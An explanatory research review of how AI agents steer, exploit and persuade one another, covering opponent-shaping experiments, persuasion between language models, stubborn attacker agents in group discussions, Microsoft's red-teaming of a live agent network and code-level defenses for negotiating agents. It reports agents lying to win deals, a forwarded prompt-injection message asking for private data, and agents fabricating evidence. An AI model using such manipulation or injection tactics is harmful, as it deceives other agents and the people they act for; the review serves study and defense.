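An ordinary learner in the steering agent's place estimates that raising r would reduce its score by c points with no gain in return, so it lowers r. Once r is below 1/3, the target earns less by cooperating more, so it learns to defect, and both players end up with 1 point each.

A LOLA agent also counts what happens next. If the target learns at a rate η, its next step changes c by η(3r − 1). Raising r by a small amount therefore raises the target's next c by 3η times that amount, and each unit of c is worth 3 − r to the steering agent. The full slope is

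−c + 3η(3 − r)

With r and c both at 0.5 and η at 0.1, the slope is −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25. Because the slope is positive, the LOLA agent becomes more willing to return cooperation, and the target learns to cooperate.

In general, let θ stand for the steering agent's adjustable numbers and φ for the target's, with U and W as their payoffs. The steering agent follows the slope

∂U/∂θ + η × ∂U/∂φ × ∂²W/∂θ∂φ

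The second part of LOLA's update comes from differentiating through the target's learning step. Two LOLA agents that train together in the Prisoner's Dilemma can learn to play tit for tat.

With LOLA, the agent has to know the target's learning rule, and it looks only one step ahead. The calculation also involves pairs of parameters, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the model's size. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, call this impractical for language models, which have billions of parameters.

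Model-free shaping avoids the calculation by treating a series of the target's updates as one long game. The two agents repeatedly play an episode, and the target updates its policy after each one. The steering agent tries to maximize its total reward over all the episodes, so it can learn by trial and error, without access to the target's learning rule, to accept a loss in an early episode if the target's later behavior makes up for it. One such method, M-FOS, uses two linked agents, one to play and another to adjust how the first one plays. A simpler successor, SHAPER, uses a single network with a memory that persists across episodes.

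### ShapeLLM

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (October 2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi adapted this approach to language models. Both agents in their system, ShapeLLM, ran on Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from 2024. Each agent read the payoffs and chose an action by writing a single letter, without reasoning first. Both agents also saw what each had done in the previous round, but only the steering agent saw how many times each outcome had occurred since the start of the run.

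Each run had five episodes of 20 rounds. The target updated its parameters after every episode to increase its payoff per episode. The steering agent updated only after the whole run, to increase its total payoff over all 100 rounds. For comparison, the researchers also trained pairs of ordinary learners, which both updated after every episode. After training, each pair played 100 test games.

In this version of Chicken, each driver loses 5 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Matching Pennies is a zero-sum game in which the steering agent wins a point if both players show the same side of a coin and otherwise loses one. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts hare, that hunter gets 3 and the other gets 0.

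| Game | Two ordinary learners, each | Steering agent | Target | Steering agent's Stackelberg value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 4 |

The Stackelberg values, which follow from the payoffs, separate the results into two kinds. In Chicken and the Stag Hunt, the steering agent got roughly its Stackelberg value, and the target was best-responding. An agent that always went straight, or always hunted stag, could have earned as much against any target that learns a best response, so the steering agent didn't need to understand how the target learns. These two results are still useful, especially in the Stag Hunt, where 90% of the ordinary pairs had settled on hunting hare and both sides gained from the steering.

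In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Matching Pennies, the steering agent earned far more than its Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues prove that this can't last against a no-regret learner with only two actions. Such a learner's only swaps are "always A", "always B" and exchanging A and B. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the other two gains, so low regret guarantees low swap regret. The targets in these two games must therefore have had high regret.

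In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average payoffs imply that the target cooperated in more than 99% of rounds and the steering agent in about 3%. Against the same moves, the target would have earned 1.10 points a round by always defecting, so its regret was about 1 point a round, almost the highest possible in this game. This goes well beyond extortion. If the target gets at least the 1 point a round it can secure by defecting, the other side can average at most 3.67, but the steering agent averaged 3.96.

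In Matching Pennies, a player that chooses at random averages 0 against any opponent. The target averaged −0.99, which means the steering agent matched the target's choice in more than 99% of rounds, so the target had become almost completely predictable.

### Why the target kept cooperating

Part of the explanation is probably that the target had almost stopped defecting. Each of its learning updates used 100 decisions, from five 20-round games played in parallel. If it defected in about 0.25% of rounds, as the average payoffs suggest, it saw the result of defecting roughly once every four updates. That would have given it little chance to learn by trial and error that defecting earned more.

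The researchers ran into this problem even without steering. When they listed the two actions in the opposite order, both players began by cooperating in 99% of rounds, and in some training runs neither player changed. They fixed this by adding a bonus for varied play, which they list among the steering agent's settings. In Matching Pennies, also without steering, ordinary learners at the usual learning rate settled into fixed choices instead of mixing, so the researchers cut the targets' learning rate tenfold.

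But lack of exploration doesn't explain how the target came to cooperate so much. Changing the letters that stood for the two actions changed how likely the target was to cooperate at the start. Even when that probability was about 25%, the steering agent ended up with 3.98 and the target with 0.07. The steering agent generally cut its own cooperation sharply at first, held it at a level that kept the target cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest. It kept cooperating for longer against targets that started out less cooperative. The steering agent seems to have steered the target toward cooperation, after which the target failed to notice that cooperating no longer benefited it.

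That failure probably had more to do with this way of training an agent than with language models. The target could write only one letter, so it could not first reason that defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does. A table of five probabilities, trained by the same method with as little exploration, might have failed in the same way. Testing such a table would show whether the language model mattered. Letting the target learn for longer, with its own bonus for varied play, would help show whether it could recover. The published scores don't show this because they come from games played after training.

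The gain from shaping is also hard to isolate. To check whether extra information alone could explain it, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two ordinary learners a running count of outcomes. This made no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Matching Pennies, and in Chicken the winner depended on the choice of letters. But that count reset after every episode, while the steering agent's count covered all five. They also tuned the steering agent's learning settings for each game. A fairer comparison would give an ordinary learner the same memory and tuning.

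Each steering agent trained and played with one target, and the researchers trained a new steering agent for each starting point. So it is unclear whether a steering agent could manipulate a target it had not trained with. The size of the effect also varied with the prompt. When the prompt showed the payoffs as a table, the scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma were 3.50 and 0.53.

A target with high regret can still do well. In another version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the steering agent got 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. It then led the target to cooperate and kept cooperating itself. The target again had a regret of about 1 a round, since it could have earned more by defecting against the same moves. But it earned 2.86 a round, while the ordinary learners, which had low regret, earned 1.00 each. The target was steerable in both versions, and how much it earned depended on the steering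 agent's payoffs.

### Targets that learn only within their context

Few owners let an agent update its own parameters after every 20 rounds with a stranger. More often, the parameters stay fixed and the agent adapts by reading the history in its context. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026) that agents that learn this way can also be exploited. Their agents were small sequence models trained from scratch to play 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, not pretrained language models.

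The researchers first trained an agent against many random policies, each defined by its probability of cooperating on the opening move and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent learned to identify the policy it faced and best-respond to it within a single game. The researchers then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, taking a larger share of the payoff by making cooperation the frozen agent's best option.

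The frozen agent was vulnerable because it adapted well. An agent that ignored the history could not be extorted this way, but it would also do worse against the random policies.

When two of these extorters then trained against each other, both became more cooperative. Press and Dyson's extorters, which follow fixed rules, end up in mutual defection. The trained agents also adapted to each other within the game, so each pushed the other toward cooperation, and further training reinforced the change. Weis and colleagues got the same result by training agents from the start on a mixture of random policies and other learners. When they told the agents whom they were facing, or left out the random policies, the agents defected. Apparently, because these agents didn't need to identify their opponent, they never learned to adapt within a game, so neither could shape the other's behavior.

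In the closest test on larger language models, Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, with its parameters frozen and its reasoning effort set to low. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine who values each coin at 10 points and who values it at 1. The players exchange messages, propose a split, and then see both hands and both proposals. Players that always give the coins to whoever values them more average 50 points each, while two greedy players average 27.5.

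After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, and the gap between their scores kept growing. One of its tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. The result held across three training runs and in a single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort.

GPT-OSS-120B had the history of earlier rounds in its context and could have used it to stop trusting the other player. But the experiment doesn't show whether the smaller model influenced what GPT-OSS-120B learned during a game or simply found a message that worked every time. If the message worked equally well in the first round, this is ordinary exploitation of a fixed policy. GPT-OSS-120B also ran at low reasoning effort, and a model that reasoned for longer would probably not make mistakes about which move wins.

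Theory gives some reason to expect models that reason to do better. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) studies agents that guess the other side's strategy from the history and then choose a good reply. Under the paper's assumptions, such agents eventually best-respond to what they actually encounter. A target like this wouldn't accept 0.10 a round forever when defecting secures 1. It could still give in to an extorter, because cooperating with an extorter is a best response. The guarantee also concerns very long interactions, so the target could still lose a lot early on.

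Some scaffolds may instead bring back the weakness of the no-regret learners. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes negotiating agents that model the opponent's average past behavior, simulate several possible replies against that model and choose the best. This improved their results over repeated negotiations. But an agent that responds to averages resembles the target that Deng and colleagues misled, which kept avoiding middle because it had done badly with that move hundreds of rounds earlier. A counterpart could make generous concessions in the first several negotiations and then stop, and the agent's model would keep predicting concessions for some time. Giving recent negotiations more weight would shorten that delay, but would also let the counterpart build a new reputation more quickly.

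## How persuasion spreads between agents

Agents repeat what they hear to other agents. If a seller's agent convinces one buyer's agent that a product is scarce, that agent may tell other buyers' agents that have never dealt with the seller. A persuader could influence many agents this way while knowing nothing about most of them. So a persuasion experiment is evidence that an agent can steer others by modeling how they decide only if the persuader used something it knew about its targets.

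### One model persuading another

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had seven language models from 2024 and 2025, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, try to persuade each other in pairs. Three of the seven could run with reasoning on or off, which made ten versions in all. Some tests used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In these, the persuader argued for a particular wrong answer to a question the target had answered correctly. Other tests used 1,000 claims about matters of opinion. The target first supported the claim, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the persuader then argued for a different position.

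Targets gave in more often on matters of opinion than on questions with known answers. Weaker models also gave in more often than stronger ones, while the persuader's own strength made little difference. A persuader would therefore gain more by picking weak targets than by running on a better model.

When a reasoning model sent its reasoning along with its argument, targets switched to the wrong answer 21 percentage points more often on average. Reasoning also helped targets resist, as those with their own reasoning on switched 3.4 points less often when the persuader hid its reasoning and 10.4 points less often when the persuader shared it. These tests cover only resistance to wrong answers, so they don't show whether the same targets would also resist a correction.

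Zhao and colleagues replaced the persuader's reasoning with other text and measured how often the target still gave in. They found that the reasoning did not have to make sense to persuade the target.

| What the persuader sent with its argument | Targets persuaded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Its own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Its conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 62.3% |
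| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Filler added 16 points and real reasoning added 19.5, so most of the effect seems to come from length. Content still mattered somewhat, since borrowed reasoning did worse than no reasoning, perhaps because it contradicted the argument it came with. The persuader didn't need a model of the target. It argued for an assigned answer without learning why the target had chosen another, and repeating the conclusion worked at least as well as explaining it.

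Zhao and colleagues also tested chains, in which one model persuades a second and the second tries to persuade a third. On factual questions, chains were often less effective than direct persuasion. Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan-7B directly 54.2% of the time, but only 19.6% of the time through Llama 3 8B. Some loss is unsurprising if both steps have to succeed, because two steps that each succeed 54.2% of the time would both succeed 29% of the time. On matters of opinion, one chain did slightly better than direct persuasion, at 65.5% against 63.9%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the middle model restated the argument in a style that suited the last one, but a gap of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance, even if the test used all 1,000 claims.

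### From a changed opinion to changed behavior

A steering agent usually wants its target to do something, but a target that says it has changed its mind may not act differently. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call persuasion propagation, in which an argument about one subject changes how an agent carries out an unrelated task. The agent first gave its opinion on a controversial topic, such as climate engineering research. A separate model then argued for the opposite view, and the agent had to say whether it agreed and restate the position in its own words. It then wrote a program or researched a topic on the web. For comparison, some agents had a neutral conversation with the same number of turns, and others had no conversation. The main tests used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025.

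| | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research: time | 83 s | 61 s | 96 s |
| Web research: sites visited | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| Programming: time | 21 s | 51 s | 25 s |
| Programming: average size of a revision | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

Agents that had a persuasive conversation spent 56% more time on web research, visited 16% more sites, and spent half as much time programming as agents that had a neutral one. But persuasion may not explain these differences, because the neutral conversation produced the unusual behavior. On every measure, agents that had heard an argument behaved much like those that had no conversation.

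Two other results count against persuasion as the cause. Web activity rose whether or not the agent had changed its opinion, and the kinds of agent that were easier to persuade did not reliably show larger changes in behavior.

Changes in stated opinion were also an unreliable measure of persuasion. In a separate test on 56 topics, GPT-4.1 nano changed its opinion and kept the new one in 52% of trials where the researchers used no persuasive tactic, compared with 63% to 69% with one. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 87% of trials without a tactic and in at most 81% with one. Researchers who only compare opinions before and after an argument could mistake this instability for persuasion.

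Telling an agent what it believes can change its behavior. Just before a research task, Jeong and colleagues told some agents that they believed a claim and others that they disbelieved it. The believers averaged 3.2 searches and the disbelievers 4.4, about as many as agents in a neutral condition. But agents that had heard a persuasive argument searched slightly more than those in either comparison group, so a persuader could not have predicted either result from the other.

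The persuading model had no information about the target except its first opinion, and it used a tactic that the researchers had assigned. It wasn't trying to influence the later task. The experiment therefore shows that earlier conversations can have side effects, but not that one agent can use them to steer another.

### Why one stubborn agent can move a group

In a group, an agent hears several others at once and they hear it. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this with a rule that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 for groups of people. Each agent's belief is a number, such as the probability it gives to an answer, and it changes every round:

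next belief = γ × first belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × average of neighbors' beliefs]

Here γ is how strongly the agent holds on to its first belief, and α is how slowly it moves from its current one. The average can give some neighbors more weight than others.

Suppose three agents all hear each other. Agent A believes an answer with probability 1, while B and C start at 0. If all three have γ = 0 and α = 0.5, and weight their neighbors equally, they settle on the average of their first beliefs, 1/3. Now suppose A never changes its belief. In round one, B and C each add half of their own belief (0) to half of their neighbors' average belief (0.5), which gives 0.25. In round two, each adds half of 0.25 to half of 0.625, which gives 0.44.

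| Round | B and C with γ = 0 | B and C with γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

With γ = 0, B and C end up agreeing with A completely, because they keep moving as long as they disagree with anybody they listen to, and A never moves. A needs only some weight in the others' averages, not a good argument or a good reputation. Adding more open-minded agents delays full agreement with A but doesn't prevent it. If B and C hold on to their first beliefs even a little, with γ = 0.2, they stop halfway to A's position.

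The shape of the network also affects how far A sways the others. If B and C hear only A, their beliefs settle at 0.67 instead of 0.50, because they no longer hear each other's doubts. If A can reach C only through B, B settles at 0.43 and C at 0.29. When every agent hears every other, A has less effect on a larger group. With ten other agents instead of two, their beliefs settle at 0.17. But if all ten hear only A, they still settle at 0.67. A group that passes all its messages through one coordinating agent is therefore much easier to sway if that agent is the stubborn one.

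Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions with groups of six agents that spent ten rounds discussing questions about common sense and the choice of software tools. They gave one agent, the attacker, a random wrong answer and told it to keep defending that answer. On questions that the group got right without the attacker, they counted how many of the other agents started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one.

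| Position of the stubborn agent | Others' beliefs in the example | Agents misled in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Center, with the others hearing only it | 0.67 and 0.67 | 65% |
| Everybody hears everybody | 0.50 and 0.50 | 33% |
| Edge, heard only by the center | 0.43 and 0.29 | 24% |

Only the order of the rows is comparable, because the example uses invented values for γ and α. The experimental results are averages over six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The rule also fitted the discussions well, although the agents exchanged ordinary text and never calculated it. When fitted to the agents' beliefs up to round seven, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in beliefs over the last three rounds, depending on the model and the type of question.

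In idw's September 2026 press release *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem*, Samira Abedini gives the example of a company that contributes an agent to an open network and sets it up to push the group's decision in one direction. Such an agent doesn't have to model the others. The attacker in the experiment could answer the other agents' arguments but had no access to their private beliefs, and it succeeded by insisting on an answer picked at random.

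### An attacker that knows whom the group will trust

In one version of the experiment, the attacker did use knowledge of how the others would decide. The system's owner first scored every agent on ten warm-up questions. During the main discussions, each message carried its sender's score, and agents had instructions to follow high-scoring peers. An ordinary attacker gave wrong answers from the start, so it got a low score. Abedini and colleagues then tried an attacker that knew which questions were warm-ups and answered those correctly.

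| Model | No scores | Scores, ordinary attacker | Scores, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% |

The attackers in the last two columns faced the same group under the same rules, but only one knew how the group would assign trust and acted on it. This comparison is the best evidence in this line of research that such knowledge helps an attacker. But the experimenters supplied both the knowledge and the plan, so the result doesn't show that an agent could have worked out either for itself. The informed attacker also exploited a scoring rule that applied to the whole group, without modeling any individual agent.

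### Rival persuaders on a social network

Larger networks give agents more ways to influence each other. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) simulated a social network in which agents could post, comment, like and repost. The researchers took five patterns of who follows whom from Twitter, each with 18 to 42 accounts. One agent, the persuader, had the most-followed account and argued for one of 55 policy statements over ten rounds. In half of the 4,400 runs, a second persuader argued against the statement. After every round, the researchers measured each agent's opinion using the probabilities its model gave to seven possible answers, ranging from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

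With a single persuader, 69% to 83% of agents in the four sparser networks moved toward its position by at least a tenth of the scale, depending on the model. In the densest network, only 22% to 52% did. This fits the averaging rule, since agents that hear many others give each one less weight. However, only one network was dense, and its agents may have started with different opinions from those in the other networks, because the researchers set each agent's starting opinion based on its place in the network.

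With two persuaders, average opinions ended close to the opinion the same model gave of the statement without any context. The averaging rule would predict something similar if the two persuaders had about equal influence and the model's training acted as the initial belief that agents hold on to. But many agents didn't settle on an opinion. Among those running on GPT-4o, 58% started neutral and then went back and forth, about three times as many as with one persuader.

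The study also tracked which posts each agent saw. With two persuaders, each post an agent saw directly from one of them was associated with a shift of 0.25% to 0.69% of the scale toward that persuader. An agent saw about 50 such posts from each side, so the total shift could reach a third of the scale. Posts relayed by other agents generally had smaller effects, except with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where a relayed post from the opposing persuader was associated with about as large a shift as a direct one.

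When there was only one persuader, agents that saw more of its posts did not reliably change their opinions more, which is odd if the posts caused the changes. The researchers kept rewriting each agent's description of itself to match its latest opinion. This may explain the result, because a small early change could have grown without further persuasion. All 4,400 runs included a persuader, so it is hard to tell how much opinions would have drifted without one.

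The persuaders could read other agents' posts and reply to them, so they may have adapted their arguments. But the researchers did not give the persuaders a model of their targets or compare tailored messages with generic ones. The targets' messages also would not have shown their opinions reliably, because agents openly reversed their position in about 0.2% of messages and softened it in 12%, much less movement than the researchers measured.

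Ideas can also spread without anyone trying to spread them. In the simulated elections in *ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026), agents collectively became obsessed with "ink" and demanded written proof. An agent that stands to gain from a popular idea may not have started it.

### Microsoft's test of a live network

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents acted on behalf of different people. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. In one test, the researchers sent one agent a message asking for private information, with instructions to forward it to other agents. The message reached all six agents in the test group, circulated for over 12 minutes and triggered more than 100 model calls. Huang and colleagues, who ran the coffee-bean study, later wrote that such messages passed through more than 100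 agents, but in the original report that figure is the number of agents on the whole platform.

The message was closer to prompt injection than to persuasion, because the agents treated it as an instruction. It also didn't involve modeling how the agents decide. The text made the same request of every agent, and each agent chose the next recipient itself.

In another test, the researchers spread a false accusation against one agent by getting a second agent to post it and nudging a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of those agents invented further evidence. Agents that treat repeated claims as independent can become far too confident. If an agent gives a claim even odds and considers an accusation twice as likely when the claim is true, one accusation should raise the odds to 2 to 1. Ten independent accusations would raise them to 1,024 to 1, but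 ten copies of the same accusation should leave them at 2 to 1.

Microsoft Research came closest to modeling its targets when it used three accounts that vouched for each other. The researchers correctly predicted that cautious agents would look for confirmation, so they had the other two accounts provide it. Many agents then disclosed private information, though some refused because they didn't accept agreement among strangers as proof. As with the trust scores, people made the prediction, and it was about how agents behave in general.

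Caution spread through the network too. One agent wrote a post about protecting privacy that became one of the most popular on the platform. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

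## Making an agent harder to steer

An agent's owner can change its code, prices and training, but can't count on other agents to spread caution. The easiest defense is a check that runs outside the language model. In the coffee-bean market, the seller's scaffold could reject any sale below $4 a bean, whatever the model had agreed to. This would have stopped every losing sale that Huang and colleagues recorded, because the check only compares the price with $4, so an invented treaty can't affect it.

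### Limits outside the conversation

Many agents' limits are stated only in their prompts. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, gives its buyer a rule never to accept a price above its reservation value, the most it is willing to pay. But a language model reads such a rule alongside everything the other side writes, and may not follow it.

Nakash and colleagues tried three ways of strengthening written rules in customer service agents running on models from 2024. They told the agent that its policy outranked the customer's requests, repeated the whole policy before every reply, or repeated only the parts that applied to the request. Repeating the policy helped, and repeating only the relevant parts helped more, but telling agents that the policy outranked requests was not enough to make them follow it. CRAFT, the team's system for planning around an agent's rules, still succeeded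 at least once in four attempts on more than 80% of requests against the best of these defenses.

One of CRAFT's lies was that the customer had bought travel insurance. A scaffold that checked the booking record before allowing a cancellation would catch this lie, because nothing the customer writes can change the record.

The check has to cover every term of the deal. A price floor would not stop a car seller's agent from keeping the price at $35,000 but adding a luxury interior, a longer warranty and free delivery, so the code needs a cost for each term. The check also has to take its figures from a source the other side can't influence. If the scaffold lowers the floor whenever the model reports an emergency, the other side can again lower it by inventing one.

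A limit like this does not protect the seller's share of the gains above it. A buyer that knows the coffee seller's floor can offer $4.01 and leave the seller one cent per bean. The training setup in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* enforced this kind of cost limit in software, intercepting any reply in which the seller broke it, so the buyer could not profit from that kind of mistake. The buyer, a 30-billion-parameter model, still learned to take more of the gain than models over ten times its size.

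An owner can go further and have a formula in code set every price, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their freight broker. They compared it with a broker that let GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, set prices, and both brokers negotiated with the same scripted carriers.

| | Formula | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Share of the price range kept, per deal | 69.0% | 64.2% |
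| Share kept, counting failures as zero | 44% | 45% |
| Deals with carriers that barely moved | 4.4% | 32.9% |
| Withdrawn offers per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |

The formula kept more from each deal but closed fewer deals, and the third row, which follows from the first two, shows that these differences cancel out. Taking pricing away from the model therefore did not reduce the average return, and it stopped injected text from changing the price. But the average counts a failed negotiation as zero, which makes the formula look better than it is, because a broker that fails to find a carrier still has a load to move. The formula almost never reached a deal with the hardest bargainers.

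### Leaving less to learn

The broker's formula is also easy to predict. In a ten-round negotiation with a steady target price, its offer in round t is

minimum + (t/10)^(1/β) × (target − minimum)

where β is 3 divided by the percentage by which the target exceeds the minimum. The broker thus concedes early when there is little to bargain over and late when there is a lot. Take two loads that both have a minimum of $2,000.

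| Round | Offer if the target is $2,020 | Offer if the target is $2,150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,009.28 | $2,000.47 |
| 2 | $2,011.70 | $2,002.68 |
| 3 | $2,013.39 | $2,007.39 |
| 5 | $2,015.87 | $2,026.52 |
| 10 | $2,020.00 | $2,150.00 |

A carrier that knows the formula can tell the loads apart after three offers, because the raises shrink for the first load and grow for the second. It should settle early on the first and hold out on the second. Nguyen and colleagues designed the broker never to withdraw an offer, as a sign of good faith, so the carrier risks only losing the load to somebody else. They tested the broker against scripted carriers and carriers that ran on a language model, but not against any that knew the formula.

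Keeping an agent's reservation value secret takes more than not mentioning it, because the other side can try to infer it from the agent's offers and language. The prompt in *TERMS-Bench* forbids the buyer to reveal its limit, but also tells it to infer the other side's hidden characteristics from its prices and language. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a buyer's agent inferred from the seller's earlier moves that the seller's cost was probably "closer to $400".

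Some agents reveal their limits in their first message. Before training, the buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate* opened with offers extremely close to its budget. It learned to open much lower within about 12 rounds of training. Over the next eight or so rounds, it often deadlocked, until it learned to open low and still get a deal.

A seller can avoid the problem by never lowering its price, since buyers then have no concessions to predict. The seller in the earlier example has a $4 cost and asks $8, $7, $6 and then $5. Suppose half its buyers value the good at $9 and half at $6. If they take the first price they can accept, the first group pays $8 and the second pays $6, so the seller's profit averages $3 per sale. If they know the sequence of prices, they all wait for $5 and the profit is $1 per sale.

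| Seller's rule | Average profit if buyers take the first acceptable price | Average profit if buyers know the rule |
|---|---|---|
| $8, $7, $6, $5 | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| Always $6 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Always $8.90 | $2.45 | $2.45 |

With a fixed price, knowing the rule doesn't help a buyer, which can only buy or leave. But the seller gives up the extra profit it made by charging different buyers different prices. If a share f of buyers know the rule, the seller earns 3 − 2f dollars on average with falling prices, so a fixed price of $6 earns more once over half the buyers know the rule.

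A fixed price of $8.90 is better for the seller once 27.5% of buyers know the rule, but it turns away every buyer who would pay only $6. It is also riskier if the seller has misjudged its market. If the keener buyers valued the good at only $8.50, the seller would sell nothing at $8.90 but would still earn $2 from every buyer at $6.

Randomization can protect a seller that wants to keep some flexibility. Suppose the seller asks $8. If the buyer declines, the seller ends the negotiation two times in three and otherwise makes a final offer of $6. A buyer that values the good at $9 gains $1 by paying $8 at once. Waiting gains it $3 a third of the time, which also averages $1, so even a buyer that knows the exact odds has no reason to wait.

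The seller averages about $2.33, which is more than with a fixed price of $6 but less than with a fixed price of $8.90, and two thirds of the $6 buyers leave without a deal. The seller's scaffold should also draw the random number and enforce the result. If the seller can return with another offer after ending the negotiation, buyers have a reason to wait again.

An agent can also withhold its preferences, but then it misses trades that would help both sides, like the luxury interior that was worth more to the buyer than it cost the seller. A sensible compromise is to disclose how it ranks the options but not how much each is worth to it, so the other side learns what to offer but not how much it can charge.

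These calculations treat each sale as separate. A seller that revises its prices after every sale also reveals how it learns. It would need something like a no-swap-regret algorithm to limit how much a patient buyer can gain from knowing this.

### Training an agent to reciprocate

Agents that meet repeatedly can protect themselves by cooperating only with those that cooperate. Piche and colleagues trained language models to do this after finding that ordinary reinforcement learning did not teach it.

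Their main test was Trust-and-Split, the coin-splitting game in which a small trained model misled GPT-OSS-120B about which hand wins. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other. If the players together ask for more than the ten coins available, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. A player that always asks for all ten therefore gets at least five, which are worth 27.5 points on average.

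Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by having them play against copies of themselves, rewarding each player for its own score. All of them became greedy in Trust-and-Split and in two simpler games. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins. Greed was each copy's best response to the other, so they never learned to play in a way that would earn both almost 50 points.

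Rewarding each player for the total score produced cooperators that averaged 49.9 points each when they played together. Against a greedy agent, these cooperators averaged only 17.5, while the greedy agent got 50.6. The greedy agent scored just 0.7 points more than a cooperator would have in its place, but its partner scored about 32 points less.

Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues introduced for small networks in 2025, changes how much credit each action gets during training. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than usual. Piche and colleagues measured this by replaying a game several times with the same hands and comparing each result with the average of the others. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage for the agent itself. Advantage Alignment instead uses

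credit in round t = Aₜ + w × d × Bₜ × Σ dᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ, summed over earlier rounds k

where A is the agent's own advantage, B is the other player's advantage, w sets the strength of the new term, and d is a little below 1, so that recent rounds count more.

Suppose the agent loses 1 point by cooperating now and the other player gains 3, so A is −1 and B is 3. Let w be 1 and d be 0.9. If the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was +1, the new term is 0.9 × 3 × 0.9 = 2.43. The total credit is 1.43, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. If the earlier advantage was −1, the new term is −2.43 and the total credit is −3.43, so the agent becomes less likely to cooperate. Ordinary training would give cooperation a credit of −1 in both cases. The agent therefore learns to help its partner when earlier rounds have gone well for the agent, and to punish its partner when they have gone badly.

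Unlike LOLA, this method needs no calculation over pairs of parameters, so it works at the scale of a language model. It needs the other player's rewards, but only during training. Piche and colleagues also trained the agent against saved earlier versions of itself, so that it wouldn't adapt only to the latest one.

The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split. All the agents here are versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024.

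| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against a greedy partner, the Advantage Alignment agent earned only 1.3 points less than it could have guaranteed itself by always asking for everything, while the cooperator earned 10 points less. The greedy partner got 30.0 points, whereas another Advantage Alignment agent would have earned 41.6 in its place, so being greedy no longer gave the partner an advantage.

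The last row is less reassuring. The agent partly exploited partners that always cooperate, and a similar game without messages gave the same result, at 134 points to 103. An agent trained this way is harder to steer, but it may also take advantage of others that are easier to steer. (If it does so deliberately, it should cap its possible losses, as the poker agents in the work on safe exploitation did.)

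Piche and colleagues then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new opponents to maximize their own reward against them. These opponents learned to cooperate, whereas the same training against GPT-OSS-120B had produced an opponent that exploited it. But GPT-OSS-120B had no training in this game, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Advantage Alignment. A frozen greedy agent would have been just as hard to exploit, but an agent trained with Advantage Alignment can also cooperate.

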